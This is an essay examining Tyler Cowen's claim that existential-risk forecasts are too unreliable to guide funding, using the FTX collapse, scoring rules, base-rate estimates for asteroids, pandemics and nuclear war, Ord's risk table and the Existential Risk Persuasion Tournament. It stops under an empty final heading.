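# Can existential risk be forecast, or should funders invest in talent and institutions instead?

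## The argument and its terms

Existential risks are dangers that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control are among the most discussed. Philosophers made these risks a subject of study around the start of this century, and some wealthy donors have since paid for work to reduce them. One way for donors to decide what to fund is to estimate how likely each danger is, keep improving the estimates, and pay for work on whichever looks worst. Another is to fund capable people and sound organisations, hoping they will be useful whichever danger arises.

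In November 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen argued for investing in people and organisations, and gave a reason to distrust estimates of existential risk. He was addressing effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Days earlier, the movement had suffered a disaster when FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. The collapse left customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). FTX's money had financed the Future Fund, a philanthropy for humanity's long-term future that opened in February 2022, made around $100 million in grants and shut that November, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

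Cowen makes his argument in five sentences in *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He writes that hardly anyone around the Future Fund saw the threat to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubts their ability to predict existential risk in general, which involves far more complex and distant systems. He adds that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty. He generally prefers "to invest in talent and good institutions" rather than try to "fine-tune predictions". If effective altruists draw lessons from FTX, he wants this to be one of them.

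### Existential risk and lesser disasters

Cowen's opening line is a pun. In business, a firm faces an existential threat when it may fail, and FTX's bankruptcy was that kind of threat to the Future Fund. The fund's staff used the term much more narrowly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its narrow meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Bostrom classes these as endurable risks, however horrible. He also notes that a disaster humanity can endure may still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

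The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Humanity could lose its potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Ord refers to humanity where Bostrom refers to intelligent life, but their definitions are closer than the wording suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean to leave out the value of other animals, the environment or any species that might succeed ours.

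A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. The threshold is a matter of convention. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, set it at the death of 10% of people within five years.

Classifying nuclear war as an existential or a global catastrophe requires a guess about what would happen over the thousands of years after it. Cowen discussed nuclear war in *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism*, an online talk hosted on 15 December 2022 by CEPPA, a philosophy centre at the University of St Andrews. He granted that a major nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but he thought it would set them back many millennia, with no obvious path to recovery and no means of deflecting an asteroid. If he is right about recovery, such a war is an existential catastrophe on Ord's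 definition. If the survivors could rebuild, it is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and a donor who cares above all about existential risk would give it less weight.

### Forecasts and how to grade them

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, so "AI could be dangerous" is not a forecast. The Future Fund published numbers that come much closer to this definition. In September 2022 its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, gave a 20% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043, and a 60% chance by 2100. He defined AGI, roughly, as software that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or anything else that would transform the world as much. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or drastically curtail its future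 potential.

The fund then offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved its 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Cowen's post gives no example of fine-tuning predictions, but this contest is a very clear one. Beckstead wanted it because the fund's interest in AI rested on judgement calls that he thought outsiders had scrutinised too little, and because better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The contest was still open when FTX went bankrupt, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

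A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happens. Nobody can check calibration from a single forecast, and calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

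A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is in, and it penalises that sort of uninformative caution as well as plain error. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two best-known rules are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

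Lower scores are better under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Beckstead gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2043, and an imaginary sceptic gives 10%. If AGI has not arrived by then, Beckstead gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the sceptic a better 0.01; their logarithmic scores are 0.22 and 0.11. If it has, Beckstead does better, with 0.64 against 0.81 on the Brier rule and 1.61 against 2.30 on the logarithmic one. The logarithmic rule penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of infinity.

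Under both rules, a forecaster also gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The Future Fund's questions involve a long wait for answers, since a forecast about 2043 may not be scored until then. To check its own judging, the fund planned to use a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. Beckstead conceded that nobody had shown that this accuracy extended beyond shorter-term events, and described the superforecasters as a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people.

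An older worry is that some events may have no usable probability. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk from uncertainty. With risk, people can work out the probability, either from a known mechanism, as with dice, or from a large class of similar cases, as when an insurer prices fire cover. With uncertainty, the situation is too unusual to belong to such a class. People still form estimates and act on them, but they have no frequencies to check them against.

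Beckstead's numbers are the odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and betting against. He does not claim that they measure risk in Knight's sense, and his announcement says they do not rest on detailed published models and strong empirical regularities. On this subjective view of probability, a person can assign a number to anything they can bet on, however unusual the event. A follower of Knight can accept this and still object to how a funder uses the number. Two careful people may hold very different odds on the same question, with no shared body of cases to bring them closer to agreement. A donor who moves millions because the figure has dropped from 15% to 7% may therefore be responding to little more than a change of mood.

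### Talent and good institutions

Cowen's post defines neither "talent" nor "institutions." Talent is easier to define because he funds it. His program, Emergent Ventures, gives grants to talented young people, which is how he described its purpose at St Andrews. Talent funding in general means giving grants to chosen people, with few conditions on their projects.

In the same talk, Cowen said that effective altruism seemed to attract far more talented young people than anything else he knew of. The best of his own applicants repeatedly turned out to have ties to the movement. A month earlier, he had dismissed the foresight of people at its centre. The two opinions are compatible if talent and foresight are different things, but then talent, as Cowen uses the word, does not protect against the lack of foresight he complains about.

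An institution is an organisation, or a lasting set of rules, that shapes how people decide and are held to account. The talk only hints at what he would fund. He called the United Nations powerless and expected no transnational body to have real influence over AI, so he seems not to have had global regulators in mind. He considered nuclear war a larger risk than AGI and wanted more people to study and debate the dangers over Ukraine and Taiwan, though he admitted that neither he nor effective altruism had anything in particular to add.

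Cowen said that such questions resist the usual EA treatment because their answers are not very "legible". By legibility he meant that a donor can explain the reasons for a grant in a way that others could follow and reproduce, as they can for malaria nets. If no one can say which project would lower the chance of a war over Taiwan, backing people with good judgement and letting them find out starts to look sensible. Cowen does not make this connection himself, but it explains his preference better than anything in the post.

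The Future Fund always had aims beyond forecasting, and Cowen knew this. When the fund launched, he reprinted its announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) and recommended it. The fund's stated interests included improving institutions and economic growth. Cowen congratulated one of its team, the Emergent Ventures winner Leopold Aschenbrenner, as a driving force behind the project. The fund also tried something close to talent funding. Future Fund (2022) describes a programme that offered 21 independent part-time grantmakers discretionary budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. Cowen and the fund therefore differ over what share of further funding should go to refining the 15% estimate.

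### Four premises

Cowen's five sentences contain, or need, four claims:

1. The failure of the Future Fund's people to foresee FTX's collapse is evidence that they have little skill at predicting existential risk.
2. Forecasts of existential risk are too unreliable to steer money.
3. Hubris and human frailty are major sources of existential risk.
4. Funding talent and institutions reduces existential risk without needing such forecasts.

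Premises 1 and 3 are close to his own words. He never states premises 2 and 4 outright, but his preference has little support without them.

Premise 1 is an inference from an easy case to a hard one. It depends on the assumptions that being close to FTX made the danger easier to see, and that spotting a failing company takes the same skill as estimating the odds of a pandemic. Cowen also cites no probability that anyone at the fund assigned to FTX's failure, so he has no forecast to grade.

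Premise 2 could hold even if premise 1 fails. If FTX is no evidence about anyone's ability to predict extinction, the forecasts might still be unreliable, because the events are unprecedented and the forecasts are scored late or never. Premise 1 would not establish premise 2 either, since it concerns only the circle around one fund, and other forecasters might do better.

Cowen cannot hold premise 2 in its most sweeping form, because he makes forecasts of this kind himself. At St Andrews he ranked nuclear war above AGI and argued that even a tiny yearly risk of nuclear war becomes large over a long enough period. With a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of one in a thousand, for example, gives about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. Cowen gave no yearly figure, but he concluded that there was "quite a good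 chance" of something like a major nuclear war within a thousand years. He can still hold a narrower version of the premise, that rough rankings of the dangers are possible but refining them further is not worthwhile.

The other premises give little support to premise 4. A donor who accepts the first three could just as consistently give up on reducing existential risk and buy malaria nets, a use of money that Cowen endorsed without reservation at St Andrews. To favour talent and institutions, the donor needs evidence that such grants reduce existential risk. Premise 3 even weighs against funding talent, because gifted people are capable of hubris too, and a grant with few conditions leaves them freer to act on it.

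## What the failure to foresee FTX's collapse shows

Cowen assumes that people close to FTX were well placed to see the danger, but the evidence for this is mixed. The bankruptcy papers show that FTX's leaders hid the worst of the danger even from some of their senior staff. However, according to reporting on the years before FTX, former colleagues of its founder had warned leaders of effective altruism about him.

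### The collapse

FTX was an exchange that held its customers' money and cryptocurrency while they traded. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency for its owners' profit. In early November 2022, a leak of Alameda's balance sheet made outsiders doubt that the firm was sound. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that he would sell more than $500 million of FTT, a token that FTX had created. According to *Sadly, FTX*, an account of the crisis, other holders sold too, and Alameda spent its capital in a failed attempt to hold the price at $22. Bankman-Fried insisted that FTX had every customer's deposit, but customers withdrew about $5 billion before FTX stopped paying them.

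An exchange that keeps its customers' assets can survive a run like this by returning them. FTX could not, because Alameda had been using them. *Timeline of FTX collapse* shows how quickly the end came. Binance agreed to buy FTX, then backed out on 9 November. The next day FTX was seeking $9.4 billion in rescue money, and a Bahamian regulator froze its assets. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and an appeals court has upheld the conviction.

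John Ray, a restructuring specialist who had worked on Enron after its collapse, replaced him. Within a week, Ray told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022): "Never in my career have I seen such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had apparently never held a board meeting. FTX had no accounting department and no accurate list of its bank accounts, and Ray's team could not work out who all the employees were. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that soon deleted his messages, and encouraged employees to do the same. The group also did little or no liquidity forecasting, the routine work of estimating whether a business will have enough cash to pay what it owes.

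### What people near FTX could see

The fraud was much harder to see than the emojis, which a curious visitor might have noticed. Ray describes software that concealed the misuse of customer funds, and a secret exemption for Alameda from parts of FTX's system for automatically closing traders' positions when their losses grew too large. He thought that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the shortfall, and that some of them were among the people it hurt most. This was an early judgement, made six days into the job, but he had no obvious reason to be kind to the old management.

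Outsiders with a lot to lose also failed to foresee the collapse. FTX's main international company had about 600 outside shareholders. Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) reports that some of the world's most sophisticated investors had recently valued the business at tens of billions of dollars. Auditors had signed off on the exchanges' 2021 accounts, though Ray told the court not to rely on those accounts.

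The Future Fund's staff could have recognized the risk to their funding without inside information or any suspicion of fraud. Their money came from one man, whose fortune came largely from a crypto exchange that had opened in May 2019. A hack, a market crash or a lawsuit could also have ended the fund, and Cowen's phrase about the existential risk to the fund covers all of these possibilities. The staff's failure to detect the fraud is understandable, but failing to consider that the money might stop would be much harder to excuse.

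They may also have known things that most investors did not. *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, a March 2023 TIME investigation, reports that four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried in April 2018, a year before FTX opened, and offered to buy him out. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, so they resigned, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

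Four people told TIME that Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to leaders of the movement around that time. These included the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Beckstead, who did not yet run the Future Fund. TIME's sources say that those who raised concerns were met with excuses about start-up squabbles, or told that it was one person's word against another's. MacAskill has since written that he heard about the dispute only afterwards, that both sides made claims, and that he had no view about who was more in the right.

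None of the people who gave these warnings foresaw a fraud on this scale or pointed to a specific crime. An early Alameda employee adds, in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, that those who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. That is a fair defence against the charge that the leaders knew about the theft, but it does less to justify depending on Bankman-Fried. A former Alameda engineer told TIME that in 2018 the firm did not know how much money it had, which is close to what Ray found at FTX four years later.

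At least one person in the leaders' circle came close to raising the problem. A comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* quotes a leadership chat message that the New Yorker had published. Its writer warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get much worse. The writer had no idea how likely that was, and treated it as a public relations problem.

Nobody outside the fund knows whether its staff ever estimated the chance of losing their donor. Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way. MacAskill says his lawyers, and later the investigators, opposed his speaking publicly. Their silence may have been prudent, but it means Cowen and his critics are arguing about the judgement of people whose reasoning they have not seen.

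### Forecasts on record

Other people did estimate the risk. In May 2021 Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a single forecast, opened the question *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021), which covered the period up to the end of 2022. The combined forecast of 39 users was a 2% chance of default.

The 2% forecast scores 0.96 on the Brier rule and 3.91 on the logarithmic rule, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. One bad score proves little about calibration, but Metaculus users also rated FTX the safest of three exchanges. They gave 5% in *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* and 3% in *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets*. The gaps are small and the numbers of forecasters differ, so I wouldn't read much into the order,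 but it gives no sign that users were especially worried about FTX.

The question closed in March 2022, nearly eight months before the collapse, so its users could not react to the leak or the run. That November, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted public betting markets on whether well-known people would end up in a scandal. If the market stood at 1% beforehand, associates who said they could not have known were right, whereas 66% would mean the people who had pointed to red flags were right. By this test, Metaculus's 2% would be evidence that the fund's staff did not miss what the general public could see. It would not show what they should have concluded from the private warnings, which Metaculus's users had presumably not heard.

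One member of the movement later reported a higher figure from a private log. In November 2021, thinking of hacks and bad investments, they had put the chance of FTX customers losing their funds at 10% a year. By March 2022 they had cut it to 5%. They say they grew less worried because FTX had survived a fall in the crypto market, received investment from the venture capital firm Sequoia, and passed an audit. Sequoia and the auditors had also missed the problem.

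Even so, a 10% annual chance of failure is high for a philanthropy that plans for the long-term future, because it implies about a 41% chance of failure within five years. A forecaster could have warned the fund that it might well not last, even without suspecting fraud.

### Does missing FTX count against other forecasts?

Many of Cowen's critics think his argument depends mostly on a pun on "existential risk." Companies fail all the time, and an analyst can learn from thousands of past failures. But knowing how companies fail does little to help estimate the odds of an engineered pandemic.

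Alexander turned this objection into a parody of press coverage on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In it, a leading climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting, and a reporter asks why anyone should trust his temperature forecasts for 2200 when he could not predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. One reader wrote in the comments, in effect, that effective altruists should be held to a higher standard because they offer to do good more cleverly than everyone else. Another replied by asking whether they had ever claimed to be good at judging the solvency of crypto exchanges.

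Defenders of Cowen used a different example, in which a climate organisation builds its headquarters on a flood plain, buys no insurance and loses the building in a flood. People would reasonably think less of its ability to assess climate risks. Cowen's defenders see the Future Fund in the same position, because it offered general skill at spotting ruin but failed to foresee its own collapse.

The flood-plain case works because floods are part of the organisation's subject, whereas crypto accounting was never part of the fund's. But other scientists can check the climatologist's models, so his judgement about other things hardly matters. The fund's forecasts couldn't be checked in this way. Beckstead's 15% for an AI catastrophe rested on judgement calls, as he said himself, and evidence of poor judgement elsewhere is some reason to trust such a forecast less.

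A past mistake does more damage to a forecaster's credibility the closer it is to the new question. One critic of Cowen imagined an unknown forecaster who predicts an outbreak of "pigeon flu" next month, with arguments too technical for the listener to follow. The listener might discover that this person had been badly wrong about Covid-19, Ebola and several other outbreaks, had made elementary errors in a paper on statistics, or had a dismal record at video games. Each would be some evidence about general competence, but the failed outbreak forecasts would be by far the most damaging. The critic considered the failure to foresee FTX's collapse similar to the statistics errors, embarrassing but only indirectly relevant. That seems about right for the fund's numerical estimates.

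Another objection is that there was no bad forecast. So far as anyone knows, the fund's staff never considered whether FTX was safe, whereas they had thought hard about AI and pandemics. The same critics add that the fund had invited the public to propose projects, and apparently nobody suggested investigating Bankman-Fried. Cowen, who had interviewed him, could have submitted a proposal too. They conclude that the risk was hard to spot. That inference is weak, because people who want a grant have an obvious reason not to propose investigating the donor.

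Failing to ask the question is still a failure, though. A funder has to choose which questions to forecast before anyone can answer them well, and it could overlook an existential danger that nobody has listed. Whether the fund was prone to that mistake depends partly on why it overlooked FTX. If the staff avoided an awkward question about their donor, they might also avoid questions about dangers in which the donor had a stake, even if they looked hard at asteroids and pandemics, as a funder of this kind has every reason to do. Ray lists the AI company Anthropic among the investments of Bankman-Fried's group, so a fund that studied the dangers of AI depended on a man who stood to profit from building it. Nothing suggests that this affected the 15% estimate, but a funder could repeat the FTX failure in a case like this.

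### Putting numbers on the dispute

Bayes' rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Start with a prior, the probability that the group is skilled before anyone hears about FTX. Then ask how often a skilled group would miss an event like this, and how often an unskilled one would. These two chances are the likelihoods. The updated probability is:

P(skilled | miss) = P(miss | skilled) × P(skilled) / [P(miss | skilled) × P(skilled) + P(miss | unskilled) × P(unskilled)]

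The numbers in this example are invented, starting with a 50% prior that the group is skilled. Someone who emphasizes the secrecy at FTX might think that skilled groups would miss the collapse 80% of the time and unskilled groups 95%. The chance that the group is skilled then falls to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475), or about 46%. Someone who emphasizes the warnings might put those rates at 30% and 90%, which would lower the chance from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%.

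| Chance of skill before FTX | If misses are 80% and 95% likely | If misses are 30% and 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 46% | 25% |
| 80% | 77% | 57% |

Both people accept that the group missed the collapse, and both reason correctly, but they disagree about how likely a skilled group would be to miss it. Ray's account of the concealment and the 2% on Metaculus make such a miss seem more likely, while TIME's account of the warnings and the group's reliance on one crypto fortune make it seem less likely.

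The example doesn't specify what the group is skilled at. Suppose the harsher likelihoods apply to general judgement, so the chance that the group has good judgement falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose also that 60% of groups with good judgement are skilled at forecasting existential risk, compared with 40% of other groups, and that the FTX miss bears on that skill only through general judgement. The chance that this group can forecast existential risk then falls from 50% to 45% (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4). If the two skills are much more closely related, with 90% and 10% in place of 60% and 40%, it falls to 30%.

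The pigeon flu critic in effect argues for the looser link, while Cowen's argument depends on something like the tighter one. No one has measured the link for groups like the Future Fund, but the looser one is more plausible because judging a donor differs from judging a pandemic. If the looser link is right, failing to foresee FTX's collapse lowers the probability that the group is skilled by only five percentage points, which would change the conclusion only of someone who was already close to undecided.

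## How existential risk is estimated

Cowen's second premise is that forecasts of existential risk are too unreliable to guide funding. Examining how people make these forecasts is a fairer test of that premise than FTX. The forecasts vary enormously in quality. Researchers estimate the danger from asteroids using thousands of observations and well-tested physics, while most of the figures for AI come from asking people what they think.

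In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can cite how often similar events have happened, derive the number from a trusted model of how the event would come about, or ask people to trust her judgement. Asteroid impact is their only example of an existential risk for which past observations and a model together justify an estimate.

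### Asteroids

Nobody has witnessed an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but small objects hit Earth all the time. Larger impacts are rarer, and the rate falls with size in a fairly regular way. Write *f*(*E*) for the yearly number of impacts with an energy of at least *E*. The relationship is roughly a power law:

*f*(*E*) = *f*(*E*₀) × (*E*₀/*E*)ᵇ

Counts of small impacts give the rate *f*(*E*₀) at some modest energy and the slope *b*, and the formula then gives a rate for impacts that nobody has seen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that impacts of energy *E*₀ or more happen once a year and that *b* is 0.9. Impacts a million times as energetic would happen about once in 250,000 years. If *b* were 0.8, they would happen about once in 63,000 years. An error of 0.1 in the slope therefore changes the estimate by a factor of four, which is still less than the disagreement between estimates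 of the risk from AI.

Researchers also need to know how large an impact would have to be to threaten civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics show how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

Astronomers can improve on the average rate by tracking individual asteroids. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none was on course to hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% still posed a danger, so the chance for the next century fell to about 1 in 120,000. Most such impacts would leave survivors, and Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from any asteroid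 or comet at about 1 in a million.

This number leaves out any attempt to deflect an asteroid. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought that was right, because a funder wants to know how bad the danger would be if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity. Companies also work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people can therefore give different odds of an AI catastrophe simply because one expects more safety work.

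### Pandemics and nuclear war

Natural plagues have a long historical record, so forecasters can start from a base rate. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes the rate of major natural plagues as about 25% per century. If the yearly chance *p* is constant, then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.75, which makes *p* about 0.29%. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of at least one such plague is 1 − 0.75^0.78, or about 20%.

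The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Alexander considers both reasonable, because medicine and epidemiology are better than they were for most of the centuries in the record. But we can't determine from the record how much to lower the estimate for these improvements, and air travel could be a reason to lower it less. The estimate also depends heavily on how deadly a plague must be to count. For a natural pathogen that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was only 1%.

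The nuclear record is much shorter. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which gives 80 full years, 1946 to 2025, without an event. Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to turn such a record into a probability. After *s* events in *n* years, the rule gives the chance of an event in the next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1 in 82. If there have been no events so far, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 75 years from 2026 to 2100, this is 75/156, or 48%.

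Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians often use another starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. With the same 80 years of data, it gives about 28% by 2100. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and with so little data, the choice between them matters.

Near misses add some information. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An analyst can multiply the number of such incidents by the chance that each would have led to war. Suppose there were ten serious near misses in the 80 years, each with a 4% chance of escalating. The yearly risk is then 0.5%, and the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 is about 31%. With a 0.4% chance of escalation, it is under 4%. Historians can debate the count,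 but nobody can observe the chance of escalation, which matters just as much. Someone who thinks Petrov's good sense was lucky will choose a higher number than someone who thinks other officers would also have dismissed the alarm.

These calculations also count any use of nuclear weapons in war, however limited. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a median 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. These medians imply that roughly one in 54 such catastrophes would cause extinction. That ratio comes from judgements about famine, nuclear winter and recovery, for which there is very little historical evidence.

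### What a survivor's record leaves out

Humanity's survival seems to be strong evidence that natural hazards carry a low risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. At one in a million a year, it would have been about 82%. Ord estimates the risk from all natural hazards except pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year, which is consistent with this record. Survival so far provides little evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or AI, which have existed for decades at most.

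*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes a problem with estimating risk from past catastrophes. People can only study the history of a planet on which they survived. For example, a catastrophe might have a 50% chance of happening on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, and wipe out all observers nine times in ten when it does. It would hit about 500 planets and leave observers on 50 of them. The 500 planets that escaped would also have observers, so only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their past. An observer who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

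The bias is largest for disasters that almost nobody survives and disappears for those that everyone survives. It affects the record of giant impacts on Earth much more than the record of small ones. It has little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war if the XPT's superforecasters are right that extinction would be rare even after a nuclear catastrophe.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias in how we should estimate these risks. A natural reply to the planets example is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a person on one planet thinks a 10% risk and a 50% risk equally likely, then finds no sign of a past catastrophe. If she counts both her survival and the clean record as evidence, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.5, and her probability for the higher risk falls from 50% to 36%. If she takes her survival for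 granted and counts only the clean record, the likelihoods are 0.99 and 0.91, and her probability falls only to 48%. The dispute is over whether she may take her existence for granted. Ignoring her survival seems odd, since she would be less likely to survive on a more dangerous planet, but philosophers have not settled how to treat evidence that every observer must have.

### Ord's estimates

For engineered pandemics and AI there is hardly any record to correct, and the estimates rest mainly on judgement. The best-known set is Ord's in *The Precipice*, which came out in 2020. He gives these chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

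| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

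Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. His AI estimate starts from what he describes as the expert view, that there is about a one in two chance of AI systems outperforming humans at almost every task this century. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive. The one in five figure is his own judgement, and it matters more than all the figures in the lower half of the table.

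Ord's estimates also account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, but says it would be more like 1 in 3 if humanity carried on as usual. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he published *The Precipice* and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

### The tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgment, and readers can't tell how much of it reflects his temperament. The XPT was designed to improve on this with many forecasters, structured argument and financial incentives. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 on AI, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, 9 on climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run dangers. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research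 Institute swaps the superforecaster and expert counts, but its own results list 88 superforecasters answering the main AI questions, more than the 80 it reports in total.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants worked in four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. In the last stage, participants could study the arguments of another mixed team before giving their final numbers. The contest covered 59 questions, and most participants spent dozens of hours on it.

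Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, and nobody could collect a reward after extinction. Before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a partial solution: testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The XPT used a version of this, called reciprocal scoring, for questions about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and more accurate guesses earned a higher score. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive explanations.

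Reciprocal scoring is supposed to encourage honest effort. If everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to guess their answers is to try hard too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this works only if effort brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt that effort helps much with AI, where there is little evidence to find. Now that the XPT's medians are public, forecasters in a future tournament could copy them.

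The headline results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* are median estimates of the risk from all causes by 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

By hazard, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 in Hadshar's summary were:

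| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The AI experts' medians were far higher, at 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for AI-caused extinction. The two pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that publicly discussing engineered diseases might inspire someone to cause harm.

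Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the relative size of the risks as well as the overall level of danger. Ord estimates that an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord's estimates include catastrophes short of extinction and cover a period about twenty years longer, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal. A donor who cared only about the size of the risk would choose biosecurity over nuclear security based on Ord's estimates, and the opposite based on the superforecasters'.

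### How firm the opinions are

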